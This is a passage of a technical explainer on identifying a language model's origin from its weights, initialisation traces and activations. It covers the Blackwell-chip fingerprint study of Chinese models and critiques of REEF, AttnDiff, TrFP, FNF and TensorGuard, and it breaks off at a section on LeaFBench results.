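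Beyond a certain point, smaller p-values add nothing, because other errors become much more likely than coincidence. If one comparison in 10,000 involves a mislabelled file or a software bug, $10^{-20806}$ is no more convincing than $10^{-10}$. Very small p-values are still useful in large searches. An examiner who compared a suspicious model with two million others would have to multiply each p-value by two million, so $10^{-10}$ would become 0.0002, which is still small.

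An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that weights can produce a tiny p-value even if they were not inherited. They took Vicuna, which derives from Llama 2, and replaced one feed-forward block at a time with a new block twice as wide. Each new block started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the old block's outputs. The robust test still matched the new first block to Llama 2's, with a p-value of about $10^{-479}$, because training it to imitate the original had produced similar neurons. The test was still right that the two models were related, since the rest of Vicuna did derive from Llama 2. Ordinary distillation is different because the student is trained on the teacher's answers, not on the inputs and outputs of individual layers.

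## Traces of the random starting weights

The tests in the previous section compare two models to find out whether they started from the same random weights. An examiner can sometimes recover part of the starting weights from a single published model. In November 2026, a study used such traces to infer which chips four Chinese companies had used to create their newest models. Other researchers look for traces of the starting weights in a model's predictions, because even an untrained model gives some tokens higher probability than others.

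### From a seed to a matrix

Before training, software fills each weight matrix with small random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If all the weights started equal, the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same updates, so they could never learn different features.

A pseudorandom number generator calculates these numbers from the seed. They look random, but the same seed and settings always produce the same numbers, which lets engineers repeat an experiment. Anyone who finds out the seed and settings can also regenerate billions of starting weights that nobody saved. The seed alone is not enough, because the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, does not promise the same results on different hardware or in different versions, as Jones (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*.

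### Why a faint remnant is enough

Training changes nearly every weight, and weight decay also shrinks what was there before. At each step it multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. After many steps, the weights are roughly

$$W = e^{-\lambda\sum\eta}\,W_0 + U,$$

where $W_0$ is the starting matrix and $U$ is everything that training added. With a decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0001, 620,000 steps leave $e^{-6.2}$, or about 0.2%, of the starting weights. If $U$ is unrelated to $W_0$ and the final weights are about as large as the starting ones, the correlation between start and finish is 0.002.

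With a correlation of 0.002, no single weight would resemble its starting value, but the correlation is easy to detect in a large matrix. The correlation between two unrelated lists of $N$ random numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$. For a billion weights that is 0.0000316, so a correlation of 0.002 is about 63 standard deviations above chance, compared with only two for a million weights.

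The remnant shrinks exponentially, so it can disappear quite suddenly. Doubling the number of steps in the example would leave $e^{-12.4}$, or 0.0004%, of the starting weights. Even with a billion weights, the correlation would then be about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance. The formula is only a guide, because the updates in $U$ depend on the weights at each step and so are not really independent of the starting weights.

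Vocabularies often contain placeholder tokens that never occur in the training text, so the model never looks up their embedding rows and gradient updates don't change them. Weight decay may still shrink such a row, but it shrinks every number by the same factor, so the row's correlation with its starting values stays at 1. For a row of 4,096 numbers, that correlation is 64 standard deviations above chance, about as much evidence as a correlation of 0.002 across a billion weights.

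### How the chip arranges the numbers

The same seed can produce different matrices on different chips. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a graphics chip divides the work of filling a matrix among thousands of threads, which run at the same time. The seed gives each thread its own list of numbers, and the threads take turns filling positions. In this small example, A2 is the second number on thread A's list:

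| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| With four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The two rows use the same lists but agree only in the first three positions. On NVIDIA's chips, PyTorch runs 2,048 threads per processor core when it fills a large matrix, so the arrangement reveals the number of cores:

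| Chip | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 SXM, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 |

Chips with the same number of cores leave the same arrangement, so the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. It can distinguish Hopper chips from the newer Blackwell generation.

### Six models that match Blackwell

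The United States requires a licence to export Blackwell chips to China. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of these chips in published Chinese models. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern in each model, then tested that combination, without further adjustment, on weights left out of the search.

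| Company | Earlier model, matching Hopper | Newer models, matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (148 cores) and V4-Pro (152), both April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (152), July 2026; K3.1-Pro (152), November 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (148), June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (152), October 2026 |

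A search this large will find some strong matches by chance. The largest of $N$ random results is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above average, which for 6 trillion is 7.7. Unemployment Labs likewise puts the best chance match at about 8 standard deviations (8 sigma). The six models' best matches lie between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and no individual test the study reports falls below 20. A single normally distributed result has a probability of about $10^{-89}$ of reaching even 20 sigma. Multiplying by 6 trillion to allow for the search gives less than $10^{-75}$, so chance is not a serious explanation.

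DePue also checked two of the matches on real chips. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that a B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99. Of these, 445 matched in every bit, so training had left them unchanged. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3 only 13 rows had survived, and a GB200 with the recovered seed reproduced all 13. The search assumes a particular way of dividing the work among threads, and these reruns confirm that real Blackwell chips divide it that way. The row count also shows how 1,385 sigma is possible, since 469 intact rows of 4,096 numbers would give about $\sqrt{469\times4{,}096}$, or 1,386.

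The method's results also matched the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed. This is good evidence, although a method that was wrong 10% of the time would still match all 24 about 8% of the time. The most relevant known cases involve Blackwell. One is NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has the 152-core pattern and, according to its technical report, was trained on the GB200 for one phase.

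Only some Chinese models matched Blackwell. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no NVIDIA pattern in it. If the search were prone to false Blackwell matches, it would probably have produced some among these models too.

Recovering the seed can also reveal how a company's models are related. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests it may be K3 with further training. However, a shared seed would count as a shared origin even if Moonshot had trained the two models separately. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, has mostly older Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently created that part later and added it to an existing model.

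### From the layout to a particular chip

Other hardware can produce the same thread layout. AMD's MI300X has more processing units than these NVIDIA chips, but an operator can configure it to use only 148 or 152, and DePue confirmed that it then arranges the numbers in the same way. The MI300X also needs a licence for export to China.

DePue told the manufacturers apart using tiny differences in how their chips carry out one of the calculations. The surviving weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash included 377 values for which the two chips give different results. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. The argument is sensible, but it relies on what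 engineers normally do rather than on evidence from the weights.

The fingerprint cannot confirm that the companies trained the models on the same chips that generated the starting weights. Filling the matrices takes very little time compared with months of training, so a company could do it on one machine and train on others. The inference is still reasonable, because large training programs often create the weights on the cluster that will train them. The study acknowledges this limit, yet one of its main findings describes the six models as reading as "Blackwell-trained". Press coverage has repeated the stronger claim. Owen cites a TechCrunch report that the companies had trained the models on restricted chips.

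The study's estimates of how many chips each company used are much less certain, because DePue calculated them from each model's size and amount of training data rather than from the fingerprint. The calculation also assumes that the same hardware did all the training. For Kimi K3, Unemployment Labs estimates 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. Antipov, reporting on the study four days after it was published, gave about 4,500.

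### Location, law and replies

Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and the starting weights would not reveal it, because they are the same whether the chip is in Shenzhen or Malaysia. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the controls restricted where a chip was shipped, not who used it. Under that reading, which was current when the six models came out, a Chinese company could have created its weights on Blackwell chips abroad without anyone breaking export law.

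According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in July, before the study appeared, that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, in breach of US rules. Kimi K3's 152-core pattern fits that type of chip, but it doesn't show where the chips were or how Moonshot got access to them.

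The fingerprint fits another accusation less well. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Bloomberg obtained documents about a deal for 32 servers with B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. A B300 has 148 cores, so those servers would not have produced the patterns in K3 or K3.1-Pro. The added part of K2.7-Code matches both a B300 and a B200, and nothing links it to that deal. Moonshot's objection predates the study and concerns the documents, so it isn't a response to the evidence from the weights.

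DePue has published sample rows and scripts for five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3. Anyone can repeat those comparisons and check the rows against the companies' own files. Jones rightly distinguishes this from an independent replication, in which someone else would recover the seeds and layouts from the full weights. On 16 November, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings.

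### The favourite tokens of an untrained model

The random starting weights also affect what a model predicts. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained model predicts some tokens much more often than others. They gave the model 2,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token scored highest for each. The most common one came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token would by chance.

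They then tried three designs with two seeds each, using sequences of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens. The embedding and output matrices were the same for both seeds, so any difference had to come from the layers in between.

| Untrained model | Seed | How often the favourite came first | Same favourite at all three lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 42 | 2.6% to 5.2% | No |
| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 43 | 3.0% to 6.75% | Yes |
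| GPT-2 style, 24 layers, 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95% to 6.35% | Yes |
| GPT-2 style, 24 layers, 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.2% to 10.2% | Yes |
| Llama-2 style, 12 layers | 42 | 0.06% to 0.07% | No |
| Llama-2 style, 12 layers | 43 | 0.06% to 0.09% | No |

The preference was very weak in the Llama-style model, although Li and colleagues describe it as consistent across architectures. The favourite token came first only six to nine times in 10,000, and it changed with the length of the sequence. Most current open models resemble Llama more than GPT-2, so a single favourite token would be a poor fingerprint for them.

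The preference comes mainly from the feed-forward blocks. A simple activation function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so all its outputs are zero or positive and have something in common even when the inputs are unrelated. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared output is $1/2$. The expected cosine similarity between the outputs for two unrelated inputs is then

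$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2}=\frac1\pi\approx0.32.$$

The similarity would be zero with a function that treats positive and negative numbers alike. The down matrix then turns the shared part into a direction in the model's coordinates, which differs from seed to seed because the matrix is random.

Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens. Before training, each token attends to all the earlier ones about equally, so averaging $T$ tokens keeps the part they share and shrinks the variance of the rest by a factor of $T$. The similarity between two sequences rises from $1/\pi$ to

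$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi+(1-1/\pi)/T}=\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. These formulas describe stripped-down blocks. In a full 12-layer model the average similarity was 0.46, compared with 0.25 when Li and colleagues removed the attention parts and almost zero when they removed the feed-forward parts.

The final vectors for unrelated texts therefore point partly in the same direction, and the token whose output row lies closest to that direction gets a higher score. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 untrained models. In 76% of cases, the token closest to the shared direction was also the one the model favoured most.

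### SeedPrints

A fingerprint based on these preferences would exist before the model had learned anything. *SeedPrints* (Tong and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests whether the weak preferences that come from particular starting weights are still detectable after training. Tong and colleagues report that the method can distinguish models that differ only in their seed, in both Llama-style and Qwen-style designs, and that it still works after large-scale pretraining and later adaptation to new kinds of text.

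They also report that existing fingerprints are unreliable early in pretraining. This makes sense for methods that depend on patterns created by training. Before training, for example, the spread of the weights in each layer depends only on the developer's settings and a little random noise, so standard-deviation curves could not reliably separate two models with the same settings and different seeds. Researchers have mostly used the invariants and spectra described earlier for a different task, recognising a finished model after someone has fine-tuned it.

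The weak result for the untrained Llama-style model suggests that a test for such models has to combine small preferences over many tokens, just as a correlation of 0.002 becomes detectable across a billion weights. An examiner can measure these preferences without reading the weights, but needs grey-box access, which means being able to feed the model arbitrary tokens and read the scores it gives to the whole vocabulary. After training, what the model has learned dominates its choice of words, so small differences among thousands of unlikely tokens would hardly ever appear in ordinary replies.

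### When training erases the start

How long the starting weights affect a model's behaviour depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition networks from starting weights of different sizes and measured the effect on final accuracy. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, average accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the size of the starting weights, although all the networks had learned their training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this gap.

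With AdamW, the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 4.7. Well-tuned gradient descent with weight decay removed it. Das and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the accumulated strength of the training method, not the number of epochs. For weight decay, they measure this strength as $\lambda\sum\eta$, which also determines how much of the starting matrix survives in the formula above.

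These results are a reason for caution about SeedPrints, since they show that ordinary training can remove the starting weights' influence on a model's behaviour. But they don't contradict it, because Das and colleagues used small image networks and varied the overall size of the starting weights, not the seed. A model's accuracy can also stop depending on its starting weights while a statistical trace of them remains. If 0.2% of the starting weights survive, they won't noticeably affect the model's answers, but an examiner with the model's weights and the right seed can still detect them. The placeholder rows in DeepSeek's model are an even clearer case, because no optimizer had changed them.

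For language models, the evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from apparently unrelated data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on those numbers, then checked whether it had become more likely to name the animal. The table gives the share of training runs in which the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student. "Data" means the order of the training text for the 160-million-parameter Pythia models and the choice of text for the OLMo models.

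| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 86% |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 37% |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 48% |
| Different starting weights and data | 19% | 37% |

In Pythia, sharing starting weights greatly affected how much one model learned from another, even though both had completed their pretraining. In the successful runs, the student's probability of naming the animal typically rose by 6.0 percentage points when the models shared starting weights, compared with 1.9 when they shared only the data order. The shared starting weights had evidently left the models with something in common that affected this learning.

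The OLMo models showed no such advantage. Students with the same starting weights as their teacher but different data did no better than students that shared neither, and students that shared only the data did best. One possible reason is that changing the training text makes two models diverge more than changing its order does. Preferences also passed between models of different sizes in 18% of runs and between models of different architectures in 14%. A successful transfer is therefore not evidence that two models began with the same weights.

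## Attention patterns and activations in a running model

An examiner who can run two models on the same text can compare their internal activity instead of their stored weights. AttnDiff, a method from April 2026, measures how a model's attention shifts when one word of a prompt changes. Other methods compare activations or gradients. These signals can survive changes that ruin a direct comparison of weights, but several of the methods also give high similarity scores to unrelated models.

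### Fixed weights and changing patterns

Attention patterns change with the prompt, unlike the attention projection matrices Q, K, V and O. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, each attention head produces an $N\times N$ table. Row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it, so each row adds up to 1. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 tables for a single prompt.

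A weight matrix is stable if further training barely changes its numbers, or an invariant computed from them. An attention pattern is stable if the original and the derived model produce similar tables for the same text. Neither kind of stability guarantees the other. The rewritings described earlier can change every number in Q and K without affecting any pattern, because they preserve the scores between tokens. Small changes to the weights can also change a pattern greatly. For example, raising one score by 2 multiplies that token's share relative to the others by $e^2$, or about 7.

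### Comparing prompts instead of coordinates

Two models may have different numbers of heads and coordinates, so an examiner usually can't compare their internal values one by one. CKA, which AWM applies to weights, instead measures whether prompts that produce similar internal values in one model also do so in the other.

Let $X$ hold one model's activations, with a row for each of $m$ prompts, and let $Y$ hold the other model's activations on the same prompts. CKA computes the dot products between rows, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and centres these two tables, which has the same effect as first subtracting the average activation from every row of $X$ and $Y$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the centred tables, calculated by the same formula as for AWM.

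Here are three invented models and four prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |

A and B both group prompt 1 with 2 and prompt 3 with 4. Every entry in B's table is twice the matching entry in A's, so their CKA is 1 even though B has an extra coordinate. C groups prompt 1 with 3 and prompt 2 with 4. Eight of the 16 entries in C's table agree with A's and the other eight have the opposite sign, so the CKA of A and C is 0.

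### REEF

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) applies CKA to activations. The method runs both models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It records the last token's activations after layer 18 and calculates one CKA score.

Models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.997 with it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.22. Llemma scored 0.996 after 700 billion tokens of further training, which had reduced its HuRef score to 0.23. The Sheared-LLaMA models, pruned from Llama 2, scored at least 0.93.

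The results for merged models are less convincing. FuseLLM-7B's developers started from Llama-2-7B and trained it to imitate the token probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. REEF gave FuseLLM similarity scores of 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as successes. But because CKA is a cosine, two models that nearly match each other must have nearly the same score with any third model. Llama 2 must therefore score between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT, so FuseLLM's 0.62 is not evidence that it learned anything from MPT. The scores for another merged model, FuseChat-7B, match those of three pruned models in the same table to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

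Other researchers have obtained much lower REEF scores for pruned models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, five of the six Sheared-LLaMA models score between 0.42 and 0.67.

### AttnDiff

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of prompts on six subjects, including mathematics, medicine and code. The prompts in a pair differ by one word that reverses the meaning, as in "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". The method runs the model on both prompts, records every attention pattern, and subtracts the first prompt's patterns from the second's. If the two prompts have different numbers of tokens, it first averages neighbouring entries to make the patterns the same size.

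Suppose that one head produces these patterns for a three-token pair:

| Token | "lines never meet" | "lines always meet" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, −0.3, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.4 |

The first row can't change, because the first token can attend only to itself. AttnDiff keeps the three largest singular values of the table of changes, however long the prompt is. Here they are about 0.49, 0.42 and 0. They measure how much attention moved, but not which words it moved to.

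AttnDiff computes three numbers for each attention head, so Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, gets 3,072 numbers for each pair of prompts. These form the model's fingerprint, a matrix with 60 rows (one per pair) and 3,072 columns. AttnDiff compares this matrix with another model's using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Fingerprinting a model of this size takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

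Zhang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, as well as three models derived from Mixtral-8x7B, a larger mixture of experts:

| Comparison | Number of models | AttnDiff scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B after up to 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning | 6 | 0.986 to 0.999 |
| Llama-2-7B after training on human preferences | 4 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
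| Llama-2-7B after pruning | 9 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Merged models and their sources | 8 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Quantised models and their bases | 6 | 0.945 to 1.000 |
| Mixtral after instruction tuning | 3 | 0.981 to 0.993 |
| Models derived from Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.911 to 0.932 |
| Llama-2-7B and unrelated models | 8 | 0.036 to 0.230 |

They also report scores of at least 0.987 for four distilled models, but they compared each student with the model that supplied its starting weights, not with its teacher. The weights had hardly changed, so this is in effect another test of fine-tuning.

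The most informative experiment compared the ordinary attention patterns, without the subtraction. Llemma then scored only 0.29 with Llama 2, lower than the unrelated Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.48. With the subtraction, Llemma scored 0.99 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.23. Long training on mathematics had evidently changed Llemma's attention patterns, but not how much they change when the meaning is reversed.

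Some of the published figures contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.988 for 36 models derived from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.90, they report no false matches and an F1 score of 0.875, which means the method found only 28 of the 36 derived models. But their detailed tables list 36 derived models, all scoring at least 0.985. With those scores, the method would have found all 36 at that threshold, and the AUC would have been 1.

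FuseLLM's scores raise a similar problem. FuseLLM scores 0.996 with Llama 2 and 0.785 with MPT, but Llama 2 and MPT score only 0.219 with each other. If all three comparisons used the same prompts, FuseLLM's score with MPT could not have been higher than about 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model derived from Gemma-2-2B to suppress its changes in attention. The score fell from 0.992 to 0.738 on the 12 prompt pairs the attacker knew, but was still 0.991 on 60 pairs the attacker had never seen. An examiner should therefore keep some prompts secret, although this was a short attack on a single model.

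### Why unrelated models can score highly

Ordinary CKA has the diagonal bias described in connection with AWM, which gives pure noise a score of 0.976 with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* shows that this falls to 0.001 with an unbiased estimator, which replaces the sum in the numerator of CKA with

$$\frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}+\frac{S_K S_L}{(m-1)(m-2)}-\frac{2}{m-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right].$$

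Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the original tables with their diagonals set to zero, $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the totals of their $i$-th rows, and $S_K$ and $S_L$ are the totals of all their entries. The two sums in the denominator change in the same way.

In the four-prompt example, there are three ways to divide the prompts into pairs, and an unrelated model might use any of them. Ordinary CKA gives model A a score of 1 with a model that uses the same pairing and 0 with a model that uses either of the others, so the average is 1/3. The correction changes the scores to 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which brings the average to 0.

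The bias explains only a small part of the problem in real models. The same paper applied REEF to 14 models from seven families. Correcting the bias lowered the average score of unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646, still far above the 0.22 in REEF's own tests. Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674), so no threshold could separate related from unrelated pairs.

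Training seems to make models more alike. In another comparison in the paper, seven unrelated base models had an average corrected CKA of 0.69. With all their trained weights replaced by random ones, the average fell to 0.46. The models had probably learned to treat the same prompts as similar because they had trained on similar text. A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, since even untrained models averaged 0.46.

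Earlier tests may have produced low scores partly because they used Llama 2 as the reference model. REEF's main comparisons with unrelated models all involved Llama 2, as did the eight for AttnDiff in the table above. The seven families in the newer test don't include it. If Llama 2 arranges prompts unusually, its descendants will match it closely and most other models won't, which makes a method look more specific than it is.

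AttnDiff also did worse in the newer test. In 672 comparisons between unrelated models, its scores averaged 0.751, and 71% exceeded 0.5. The researchers who ran the test were promoting a rival method. Related models averaged 0.988, so 0.5 is a poor threshold for AttnDiff, and a higher one might separate the two groups much better.

### Changes from layer to layer

The rival method, TrFP, follows the last token's activations through the whole model. Let $h_l$ be the vector after layer $l$, with $h_0$ the vector that enters the first layer. For each prompt and layer, TrFP records three numbers:

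$$\rho_l=\frac{\lVert h_l-h_{l-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert},\qquad \delta_l=\rho_l-\rho_{l-1},\qquad e_l=\lVert h_l-h_0\rVert.$$

The first, $\rho$, is the relative size of the layer's change to the vector. The second, $\delta$, is how much that size differs from the previous layer's, and the third, $e$, is the distance from the starting point. Suppose a vector starts at (3, 4), moves to (6, 8) after the first layer and to (0, 8) after the second. The first layer gives $\rho=1$ and $e=5$, with $\delta$ set to 0 because there is no earlier layer. The second gives $\rho=0.6$, $\delta=-0.4$ and $e=5$. Reordering or rotating the coordinates changes none of these numbers, because they depend only on lengths.

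TrFP subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer, leaving the differences between prompts. It puts the three kinds of number on a common scale, matches layers by relative depth, and averages the cosine similarity over layers and prompts.

In the test with seven families, TrFP averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.5 classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. HuRef missed 6% of the related pairs and made no false matches. Six models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B scored above 0.999 on TrFP, while the three sources of a merged model scored about 0.81 when compared with the merged model.

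These results are good, but the seven families don't include independent models that share a design, such as Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA. GhostSpec made few mistakes in its developers' own tests but later gave high scores to such models.

### Groups of units that activate together

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), released two months before AttnDiff, uses a technique from brain imaging. It treats each coordinate of a layer's output as a unit. It runs a model on ten Wikipedia passages and uses independent component analysis, a way of separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of units that become active together. The average activity of each group forms a curve over the tokens of each passage.

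FNF compares every group in one model with every group in the other by rank correlation. For example, activities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 correlate perfectly with 2, 8, 3 and 40, because both sequences have the same ranking. The method averages each pair's correlation over the passages and keeps the highest average. Since this is the highest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages, unrelated models can score well above zero.

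| Models compared | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llemma | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy with half its weights pruned | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B (both instruction-tuned) | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B | 0.32 | 0.91 |

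FNF separates different companies' models better than CKA does. Liu and colleagues treat any score above 0.5 as a strong correlation and want the method to recognise models from the same series, which makes it less useful for proving copying. The two Qwen models differ in size, and Alibaba could have trained each from its own random start, yet the pair scores higher than Llama 2 and its pruned copy. It is also strange that Vicuna, a lightly fine-tuned model, scores much lower than Llemma.

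### Gradients from random noise

Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, built a fingerprint called TensorGuard from gradients. Instead of measuring a model's error on text, TensorGuard feeds random noise $x$ into one weight matrix at a time and calculates how each weight affects the length of the output $o$. The gradient is

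$$G=x^\top\frac{o}{\lVert o\rVert}.$$

The fingerprint has 16 numbers, including the averages, standard deviations and overall sizes of these gradients, as well as the model's parameter count and a count of layers. Wu and colleagues used it to assign 50 derived models to eight base models and got 47 right.

The formula suggests that the fingerprint depends more on a model's architecture than on its weights. Since $o/\lVert o\rVert$ always has length 1, the overall size of $G$ equals the length of $x$, whatever the weights are. The standard deviation depends almost entirely on the length of $x$ and the shape of the matrix. Sizes, standard deviations and the two counts make up 10 of the 16 numbers.

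Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B support this. With five kinds of noise, the down matrices had gradients about twice as large as those of the other matrices. The down matrices in this model take inputs with four times as many coordinates, which makes random vectors twice as long. The eight base models all have different parameter counts, so a program that only compared matrix shapes might have done as well. The test therefore gives little evidence that TensorGuard can tell a copied model from an independent one with the same architecture.

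Wu and colleagues also found that REEF gave similar results for a fine-tuned model and an unrelated one. They blame the file format, safetensors, but the format doesn't change a model's activations. The high similarity between unrelated models in the later tests is a more likely explanation.

### What an operator would have to share

An operator could supply the results that any of these methods needs without releasing the weights. For the methods that use CKA, the operator could send the table of dot products between prompts instead of the activations.

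| Method | What the operator must read inside the model | What it could send |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Last-token activations at one layer | A 200 × 200 table |
| AttnDiff | All attention patterns | A 60 × 60 table |
| TrFP | Last-token activations at every layer | Three numbers per prompt and layer |
| FNF | Every token's activations at one layer | 64 activity curves per passage |
| TensorGuard | The weight matrices themselves | 16 numbers |

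None of the five papers tests a commercial service. Chat services normally return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which is not enough for any of these methods. An examiner given only a table would also have to trust that the operator computed it from the right model.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of AttnDiff that needs less access. It replaces attention patterns with the log probabilities of every possible next token, and again subtracts one prompt's values from the other's. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.82 with a derived model and 0.58 with an unrelated Qwen model, compared with 0.96 and 0.86 without the subtraction. The wider gap is promising, but it comes from only two comparisons, and the researchers have not repeated the test and no longer have the original code. The method also needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just the most likely tokens.

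## False matches, disguised copies and distilled models

Researchers often test a fingerprint on models they chose themselves, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. LeaFBench lets them test every method on the same models. The best weight-based methods make almost no mistakes on it, but they face harder conditions in practice. An examiner may have to search thousands of candidates, a copier may try to disguise the weights, and a developer may have trained a model on another model's answers without copying its weights.

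### The models in LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues began with seven base models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama. They collected models that other people had made from these by fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation, which brought the total to 65 models with different weights. They also added 84 variants that keep the same weights but run them differently, for example with a system prompt that tells the model to play Elon Musk, more random sampling, or passages retrieved from a database.

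Thirteen of the models serve as sources. Comparing each with all 149 models and variants gives 1,937 pairs. For a method that reads weights, only 13 × 65 = 845 of these pairs are distinct. Going by the list of models, 123 of the distinct pairs are related and 722 are unrelated.

The 722 unrelated pairs cover only 21 combinations of families, because the models come from seven families. Light fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so comparing ten fine-tuned Qwen models with Llama 2 adds little evidence beyond comparing one. A method that wrongly matched 13% of unrelated family combinations would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 21 independent ones.

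### How the methods scored

Zhang and Goldstein ran MDIR on LeaFBench and compared it with the four white-box methods that Shao and colleagues had tested:

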